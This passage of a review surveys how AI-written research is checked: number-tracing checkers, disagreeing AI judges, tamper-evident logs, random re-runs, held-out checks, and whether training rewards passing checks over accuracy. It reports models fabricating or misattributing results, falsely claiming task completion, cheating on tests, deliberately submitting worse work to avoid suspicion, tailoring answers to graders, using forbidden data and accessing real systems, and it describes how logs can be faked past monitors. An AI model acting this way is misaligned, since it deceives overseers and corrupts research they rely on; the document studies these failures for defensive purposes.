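Here, the AI verifier found nearly all the traceable numbers, more than the checker did, with the same precision. But over the full set of 211 claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source, the mistake that tracing is supposed to catch. The AI verifier also relied on the checker to find the entries it read.

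The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims (40%), and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. The 40% is inflated because the sample contained extra certified numbers. In an ordinary paper from this benchmark, the checker would certify only about 23% of the claims.

Of the 126 claims that the checker didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. Some of the 80 were in sentences that reported several results, and the words about the other results lowered the score. Others came from dense grids of similar values, where a decoy scored just as well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker where it can settle a claim and a language model to sort the rest for a person to review.

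On the labelled claims, the decoys did not change precision, which came entirely from comparing words. They did help the checker reject invented numbers, cutting the share of deliberately wrong values it certified from 19% to 1.3%.

### Comparing agents and judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on the 99 submissions that made claims and that it could process. These submissions contained 14,577 numbers. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents.

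They attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents. That evidence is weak, partly because they chose the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were certified, which would make the agents look alike. Also, if the checker certifies 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers with its usual precision, it must recognise at least 70% of the traceable ones, about twice its overall rate. Clearer labels in OpenAI agents' files may explain part of the gap.

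Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it looked mainly at headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing, without saving them.

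The results also depended on the judge. Of 30 submissions, the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, passed 6 on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Claude passed seven that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so the disagreement was not random. Both found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with downloadable weights.

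Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, with a failure rate 8.6 percentage points lower than the official judge's. The differences were 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the rest. With so few papers, this pattern could be due to chance. Nobody settled which judge was right where they disagreed.

### Checking a report against an organised record

An AI auditor does better when it can find the evidence easily. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every request to one of its agents. Each checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the draft report, and a separate system keeps every version of the code.

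To test this record, they took 50 claims from the system's report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different sets of alterations. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol then looked for the false claims. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 with access to the record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the record must have missed most of the false ones.

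Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems. In one, only three of six auditors noticed that somebody had changed a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary they found pointed to another file that held the true value. In the other, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was in the records but scattered across several experiments.

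Queen and colleagues also gave people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. Four others, who also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor to question, found an average of 3.5. The sample is very small, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the auditor. Every planted error contradicted the code or logs, whereas misattribution by a real agent may be harder to notice because the wrong number has a genuine entry in the record.

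### Requiring evidence before a claim

A research system can also withhold a result until the evidence for it exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates that do this.

Before any code runs, the agent has to name the run, measurements and files that will prove success, and the approval gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". Afterwards, the verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program for logging experiments. It checks that the run finished, that the promised files exist, and that any planned measurements fall within the agreed ranges.

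Chen ran three versions of the system once each on eight small tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks without evidence. Chen counted two false claims when only the verification gate was used. With both gates, Chen counted none, because seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the other.

These results don't establish that both gates are necessary. In the two cases that Chen counts against the verification gate, the gate rejected the claims, so no false claim got through. Its absence from the approval stage only caused the agent to waste time on runs with a faulty plan. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the tasks this version verified, with five in one table and six in another.

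The gates would not prevent most misattribution. If a plan required a validation loss between 0 and 5, for example, the baseline's loss would pass just as the new model's would. The system confirms that a suitable run exists, but someone still has to check that the reported number came from that run.

### When the agent writes its own record

All of these methods compare a paper with its record, so they depend on the record being accurate. An AI agent often writes the code that saves its results, so it could save numbers that the run didn't produce.

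The software that runs the agent, called a harness, usually writes the log of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One of them, SWE-agent, lost information even without tampering. If the model requested several actions in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single action, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, but every record looked complete.

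Readers are bad at telling false records from real ones. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records. One AI reader recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people recognised 37% of the altered copies.

Sealing a log with a hash chain can reveal later edits, but not entries that were false when written. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. When Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out or invent messages as it wrote its log, all 28 false records passed the hash-chain check.

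*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a general argument that a sealed log can't prove it is complete. Suppose an agent claims to have trained three models. It may have trained three and logged them all, or trained ten and logged only the best three. The log would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened. To support the claim, a checker needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that no training run can bypass. Refuting the claim is easier, because an independent record of one extra run is enough.

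### When the computing platform writes the log

A computing platform can provide that independent record. Dai and colleagues placed a logger between the harness and the model, where it copied every message in both directions. It also recorded which programs started and which files changed. The harness could not edit this log or reach the model by another route.

They then compared the two accounts, counting anything missing from the harness's record but present in the platform's log as an omission, and anything only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it did find SWE-agent's missing messages in 15 of them. The model supplier's own copies of all 708 exchanges matched the platform's log exactly.

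A harness could still falsify results in both the record and the messages it sends the model. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software test results to passes before the model saw them, so the false results also appeared in the copied messages. But the platform had recorded each test program's exit code, which showed the failure and exposed all 11 false results.

That kind of code doesn't contain a benchmark score, so a platform for research should also calculate the results. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) do this in the stricter versions of their *RewardHackingAgents* setup, where the platform logs the files that the training program opens and calculates the score with its own untouched copy of the scoring code. The agent can edit the copy in its workspace, but that won't change the official score. The separate evaluator in Anthropic's August study gave the same protection.

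Researchers who use their own computers could get part of this protection from K-Veritas, a program that Keita and Homan (2026) present in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The researcher starts an experiment through K-Veritas, which records the code, the printed results and processor activity. An outside service then signs a fingerprint of the session with a key the researcher never has. If somebody changes a number afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

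K-Veritas also counts every run started through it, including failed ones, so a report of only the best seed would come with a record of the others. It can't count runs outside the program, and someone who controls the operating system can give it false readings. It takes results from whatever the experiment prints, so a script that trained a real model and then printed an invented score would get a valid signature. A careful reader could still discover the fabrication in the saved copy of the code.

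Keita and Homan acknowledge that even a perfect record can describe a bad experiment. During one project, Queen and colleagues' system downloaded test data it had been ordered to avoid and used it to develop its model. The checkpoints recorded all of this, so anyone could have traced the model's scores to the run that produced them, but the scores were invalid because the model had used the answers. The researchers found out only when they had an AI auditor investigate where some of the model's inputs came from. They restored the last checkpoint before the download, blocked access to the data, and repeated the work from there.

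## Could AI-written research learn to pass the checks without becoming accurate?

Brown and Heathers first tried GRIM on papers whose authors had never heard of it. Developers of AI research agents, however, can train the agents to pass a check, run it on every draft, and include its manual in the training data. A check can then work as designed and still fail to separate accurate papers from inaccurate ones.

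### Calculated numbers agree with each other

Arithmetic checks catch numbers that somebody wrote down without calculating them. Most one-decimal refusal rates that an author invents at random for a benchmark of 200 prompts would fail GRIM. But rates that a program correctly calculates from a file of 200 answers always pass, whether the answers are real or invented. The same is true of means, standard deviations and p-values, because the checks test whether the numbers are consistent with each other, and correct calculations produce consistent numbers from any data.

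AI agents usually do their statistics in code, so their invented results may be consistent even without any attempt to fool a checker. For example, any averages that code calculated from the synthetic data in Yang and colleagues' tests would pass GRIM.

Searches for repeated rows and odd digit patterns can catch more, because they compare the data with what real measurements look like, but this advantage may shrink. *How AI will end science fraud* (2026), a For Better Science blog post about suspicious chemistry papers, argues that AI tools can now generate convincing research data, even raw data. It says AI can also learn to find tiny duplications, and leaves open whether fabrication or detection will win. A log that the agent can't edit is a better remedy, because it would show a program fabricating the data.

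### Three ways a check can lose its value

This could happen most directly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends partly on passing an integrity check, training will strengthen whatever helps a report pass, whether that is accurate reporting or something that only resembles it.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. A research system might write several drafts and keep one that passes, or, like FARS, check a draft before finishing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces three kinds of draft and discards those that fail:

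| Kind of draft | Share of all drafts | Chance of passing | Share of passing drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong, with inconsistent numbers | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Wrong, with consistent numbers | 10% | 95% | 13% |

Here the check cuts the share of wrong papers from 40% to 21%, but the share of errors that are consistent rises from a quarter to about 60%. A reader who runs the same check again will learn nothing, since every remaining paper passes. A stricter consistency check could remove the remaining inconsistent papers, but it can't tell consistently wrong papers from accurate ones, so there would still be one consistently wrong paper for every six accurate ones.

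*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes the same argument about human reviewers. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

A check can also lose value when models are trained on descriptions of it. The papers, manuals and code for GRIM and statcheck are public, so they are probably in the training data of recent models. This can help, because an agent trained on material about GRIM may report its sample sizes more consistently. But the agent may also be better at producing false numbers that pass the check.

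All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. Deliberate deception is a further problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors often miss sabotage of safety research.

### When is accuracy the cheaper option?

In the example, selection could not change the ratio of accurate papers to consistently wrong ones. Training might, if one kind is easier to produce. A simple model compares the two. Let R be the reward for passing. Accurate reporting costs a and passes with probability p, while the appearance of accuracy costs m and passes with probability q. Training favors accuracy when

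(p − q) × R > a − m

The left side is the extra reward that accuracy earns because the check can distinguish it from an imitation. The right side is its extra cost, such as the computing time for repeated runs or the work of tracing every number. With invented values of R = 10, p = 0.95 and m = 1, small changes in the situation can reverse the outcome:

| Situation | Accurate reporting | Appearance only | Training favors |
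|---|---|---|---|
| Check sees only the paper (a = 4, q = 0.90) | 5.5 | 8.0 | Appearance |
| Check sees the full run record (a = 4, q = 0.50) | 5.5 | 4.0 | Accuracy |
| Check sees only the paper, but software copies the results into it (a = 1, q = 0.90) | 8.5 | 8.0 | Accuracy |
| Check sees the full run record, but the experiment failed and an honest report earns only 3 (a = 4, q = 0.50) | −1.2 | 4.0 | Appearance |

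The last row may be the most important in practice. If a grader rewards success much more than an honest account of failure, even a good check may not be enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites company tests in which agents faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29%. Developers can narrow the gap in reward between success and honest failure by giving credit for well-documented failures.

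The agent doesn't have to work out which behaviour scores better, because training strengthens whichever one does. But training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes produces, so an agent that never wrote a false report during training could not be rewarded for one.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show a model learning a shortcut of this kind. They trained a very small model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for being correct. The trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, and ignored suggestions if they had been right 25% of the time or less.

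A suggested answer that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among four options. One that is right 50% of the time is useful, though doing the arithmetic would score higher. Copying the suggestion was presumably easier for the model to learn than calculating. The model was never rewarded for a wrong answer, but copying still spread because the suggestion was often right. Producing consistent numbers could become a similar shortcut for a research agent, because consistent numbers often accompany accurate results.

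### Can training teach a model to please its grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to observe directly because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers favour the same behaviour.

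To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

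| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The grader's supposed preferences again made little difference to the early version and a large difference to the late one.

The trend seems to be about the grader, rather than a result of the late version simply absorbing the documents better. Højmark and colleagues tested this using harmless preferences about coding style and compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three, while its choices between those three changed much less.

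They found a stronger effect in a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. On one style preference, the grader's influence rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

Anthropic's models show related behaviour, according to company documents that Højmark and colleagues cite. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. Opus 4.8 later powered the agents in Anthropic's August study. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

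The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 using the same method and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may differ from o3, but Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents many times, warn that a negative result can also mean the documents didn't work.

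### Why would such traits spread?

Soubki and colleagues explain how training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions, using an equation from evolutionary biology. If each output keeps the same trait score s, one training step changes the average score by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here ω is the factor by which the step changes an output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

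The same equation describes the selection of drafts. Here s is 1 for a wrong draft with consistent numbers and 0 for any other. Such drafts are 10% of all drafts, and selection multiplies their share by 1.31 (their 95% chance of passing divided by the overall pass rate of 72.5%). The covariance is 0.10 × 1.31 − 0.10, or about 0.03, which is the rise from 10% to 13% in the table. Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes between two points in training and doesn't forecast a whole run.

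Teun van der Weij and colleagues take up the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, since it helps on nearly every task, unlike a trick for one coding test. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. There, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

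Research agents probably need varied training, so this is a reason for concern. But neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested integrity checks on research papers. It is still unclear whether an agent trained to pass such checks would learn to report accurately.

The o3 experiment suggests that models can learn from descriptions of a check, since training on documents about the grader was enough to change the late version's behaviour. But the experiment used thousands of these documents in a separate round of training. The literature on GRIM is a tiny part of a model's training data, so its influence is probably much weaker.

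### The optimistic case

Most of the misreporting in the audits looked like carelessness, such as copying a real score from the wrong run. When a check penalizes these errors, the easiest fix is usually to report the right number. Newer agents also did better in Lee and colleagues' audit.

Keeping honest records may also be the easiest way to pass a demanding check. If a checker compares the paper with the code, logs and result files, a false result has to be consistent with all of them. An agent that ran the experiment as described gets most of that consistency without extra work, so even a reward-seeking model might report accurately. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time.

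This argument holds only as far as the grader can recognise accuracy. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether a lower score on a deception benchmark means a model will deceive people less. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on many such questions. Training could therefore teach an agent to keep perfect records and still draw overly favourable conclusions.

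Newer agents scored better, but Lee and colleagues let the agents read the criteria before they started, so their scores could reflect more accurate reporting in general or closer attention to those particular criteria. Better tools make accurate reporting easier, but false records may also become easier to produce as models become more capable.

### Held-out checks

A held-out check is one the agent has not been shown or trained on. The August study tested training methods this way, with a hidden benchmark that the agents knew about but could not identify. Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked with. An auditor of research reports could likewise announce further checks without describing them.

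A held-out check should use different evidence from the known checks. An agent whose code calculates every number from one file will pass arithmetic tests it has never encountered, because they all check whether the numbers are consistent. A search of the run record could reveal problems that those tests miss.

The agent should also be unable to recognise the check as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrote code in the style users were supposed to prefer, which is weak evidence about how it would behave if it did not suspect a test.

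Held-out checks become less effective over time. Once a check is published, future models may train on its description. If a company uses the results to decide which agent to release, it is selecting agents that pass. But keeping a check secret prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in it. Schmidt could explain statcheck's false alarms because its method was public. Some checks don't need to be secret, such as re-running a random sample of experiments, because an agent can know the procedure without knowing which results it will cover.

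### Should a check be part of the reward?

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. For a research agent, the trait might be numbers that contradict the logs. This could reduce careless errors, but the penalty would apply only to contradictions the check detects. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model what the grader rewards in that setting without changing its underlying preferences.

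Developers could avoid this by keeping every check out of the reward, but they would lose a way to train agents to be accurate. A sensible compromise is to train on some checks and reserve others for measurement. Developers would also have to resist adjusting the training whenever a reserved check gives a bad result, because that would indirectly train agents to pass it.

### Comparing known and unknown checks

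Held-out checks can be used to test whether an agent has learned more than how to pass the known ones. Suppose an agent's papers pass a known check and a held-out check 60% of the time each before training. After training, they pass the known check 95% of the time and the held-out one 65%. The pass rate rose by 35 points on the known check and 5 points on the held-out one, which suggests that most of the improvement is specific to the known check. The rates before training are needed because one check may be harder than the other.

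Small audits can't measure this well. If each of the four rates came from a separate set of 200 papers, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points. With 20 papers in each set, the margin would be 38 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Similar gains on both checks would be encouraging, but could also mean that the checks miss the same errors. A smaller gain on the held-out check might mean only that it often rejects accurate papers. An auditor can test for both problems by running the checks on papers whose errors are known.

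The audits of Lee and colleagues' benchmark come close to such a comparison. The agents knew the official criteria but not the number-tracing program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues later ran on the agents' papers. GPT-6-Astra did well on both, while Claude Opus 5.5 did well only on the criteria. But no one measured the models before training, and some of the numbers the program didn't certify in Claude's papers were traceable, so the difference between Claude's two results doesn't show that it had learned to satisfy the criteria alone.

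## What does a flag prove, and what does a clean result leave open?

The precision of a check depends partly on what share of the reports it examines are sound. When that share is higher, more of the flags are false alarms, so a program whose flags are nearly all correct in one collection can produce mostly false alarms in another.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of agents' reports contain an invented result, and that a check catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. These figures are illustrations and don't describe a real checker. In 1,000 reports, the check would give these results:

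| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented result | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 flagged reports, 30 (about 44%) contain an invented result, compared with 20 of the 932 clean reports (about 2%). A report is therefore about nine times as likely to contain an invented result after a flag as it was before the check, and a little less than half as likely after a clean result.

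If the check stays equally accurate, the answer changes greatly with the share of bad reports:

| Share of reports that are bad | Flags that are right | Clean reports that are still bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 44% | 2% |
| 20% | 79% | 9% |
| 84% | 99% | 69% |

Real audits have produced figures near both ends of this table. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 2 of the 135 submissions had hard-coded results, but 114 (84%) failed at least one integrity criterion. The same flag could therefore be strong evidence that something in the report is wrong but weak evidence that an agent invented a result. When 84% of reports are bad, most of those that pass this check are bad too.

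The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on why somebody ran the check. Brown and Heathers requested data for the papers that worried them most, and all nine they could examine had a real problem. A company that scans every report its agents write should expect a larger share of false alarms.

A correct flag doesn't show whether the agent knew its result was false, though there is occasionally other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding conversation in which an early version of the model couldn't run programs. It wrote a new computer opponent for a game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Outside readers can't use such a tool on a private model, and its translations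 may be wrong.

### Two checks that make the same mistakes

A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two checks each have the accuracy in the illustration, and 5% of reports are bad:

| Relationship between the checks | Double flags that are right | Reports that pass both but are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 92% | 0.9% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 55% | 1.5% |
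| The second always agrees with the first | 44% | 2.1% |

The middle row may be the most realistic for AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two replies. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two kinds of instructions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the usual formula for n judges with an average correlation r gives

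effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges this comes to about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote provides only as much evidence as three or four independent judges would.

More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. On one dataset, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Having another company's model monitor the Claude agents in Anthropic's August study, instead of Claude, may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

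*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even larger loss. When nine judges from seven model families assessed whether one sentence follows from another, their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did no better than its best member. Neither experiment used research reports, so the figures for integrity checks could be higher or lower.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much a judge's errors overlap with those of the model it checks, and notes that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the model didn't use. In a payments example it cites, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

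A monitor that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic later tried new monitors on the records. Those that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

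### Re-running a random sample

Re-running an experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the write-up. A checker picks results at random, runs the saved code again, and compares the new numbers with the reported ones.

If 5% of results fail to reproduce, the chance that n randomly chosen results all reproduce is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 results this is just under 5%, so re-running 59 will find at least one failure with a probability of 95%. To find at least one with probability c when a share f of results fail, the checker needs

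n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number:

| Share of results that fail | Re-runs for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers barely depend on how many results there are, so sampling is attractive when agents produce thousands. Even if all 59 sampled results reproduce, some of the others may be wrong. With a failure rate of 2%, a sample of 59 would contain no failures about 30% of the time. A developer should therefore also re-run any result that a decision to release a model depends on.

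Chen and colleagues point out that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by re-running them. Re-running a sample would have been feasible, though. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so 59 would take about 30 hours of GPU time plus scoring, compared with about 800 hours for all 1,601. Other experiments need much more compute. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. If one experiment took two days on eight GPUs, re-running 59 would take more than 22,000 GPU-hours.

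A sound result won't reproduce exactly if the new run uses a different random seed. Suppose a method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. The difference between two runs of the method then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A checker that allowed a difference of only 2 points would reject about half of all sound results.

Allowing a difference of 5.5 points would reduce these false alarms to about 5%. But a sample of 59 sound results would still have a 95% chance of containing at least one apparent failure. The checker should therefore repeat a mismatched experiment several times before counting it as a failure.

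A wide allowance also lets lucky scores through, such as the best of ten runs, which would be about 3 points too high on average. Averaging over the sample can reveal the problem, because lucky scores are all too high. If every reported score were the best of ten, 59 re-runs would average about 3 points lower, whereas chance alone would seldom move that average by more than 0.7. Detecting lucky scores matters because most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found consisted of re-running a method for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

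Re-running the agent's code can also reproduce its mistakes. If the program contains a hard-coded result, or trains the model on the test questions, the second run will match the first. To catch these mistakes, somebody has to read the code or write the experiment again from the description.

### Correct numbers, wrong conclusion

Suppose an agent develops a training method to make a model more honest, and tests it on 200 prompts that tempt the model to lie. The model lies on 60 of them before training and 6 afterwards. The paper reports a fall from 30.0% to 3.0%. Both figures come from the right runs, and new runs give similar results. The agent concludes that the model has become honest.

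But the training may have taught the model to recognise tests of honesty and to behave well only when it recognises one. It could then lie to users as often as before. No integrity check would find an error, because the mistake is in assuming that behaviour on the test predicts behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call this a problem of validity, which is whether a test measures what they want it to measure.

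Something similar may already have happened. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that almost never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found that the model often recognised that it was being tested, and that it misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition.

Researchers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions it, which can mislead them in the same way. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute:

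| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who saw only the first row could report correct numbers and wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. The second row has a weakness too, because the question itself may have prompted the model to think of a test.

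To look for a better measure, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. The symbol is an imperfect label because the model relied heavily on obvious cues. In one setting, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU's exam questions but only 5% of its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests.

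Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment on open models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect on the answers. A clean result on a deception test is still evidence of honesty, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, which researchers can't yet measure well.

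People can also misread an accurate record. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. The company later re-ran the models from points in the transcripts, altering the evidence, and examined their internal activity. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and that its earlier claims about their beliefs had been too strong.

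### Why could such errors go undetected?

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce many errors of this kind. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. The agents' research feeds into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

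Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to use indirect measures, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "fuzzy" because there are no clear criteria for a right answer and experts may disagree. Formal proofs are at the other extreme, since a computer can check every step and people only have to agree that the proof is of the right statement.

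When people's judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, an agent that learns from it will repeat their mistakes, and human reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

A second difficulty is combining results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the 10% is the chance that this theory is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is also 10%. Each paper could therefore state its uncertainty correctly, and an assessment that treated their errors as independent would still be far too confident.

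People's research has these problems as well, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-written research may be harder to find. Besides the effects of training on human approval and of shared weights and training data, they give three reasons:

- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model.
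- A very large number of papers makes it harder to see which ones depend on each other.
- Future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake in time, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error.

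The evidence on test awareness supports the first part of this argument, and the correlations between AI judges make shared errors in research plausible. But Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors survive review, or whether AI-written research contains more of them than human research. They propose an experiment that could help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses AI to look for them.

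A review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates how hard it is to combine evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its recommendations included a deeper investigation of test awareness. By September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its newest model as "low" instead of "very low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

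### How far do measurement and held-out tests help?

Chen and colleagues reply that many alignment failures are already measurable. In their August study, they used a benchmark to determine whether a fix for deception or sycophancy worked, so the result didn't depend on a person's opinion of the agent's argument.

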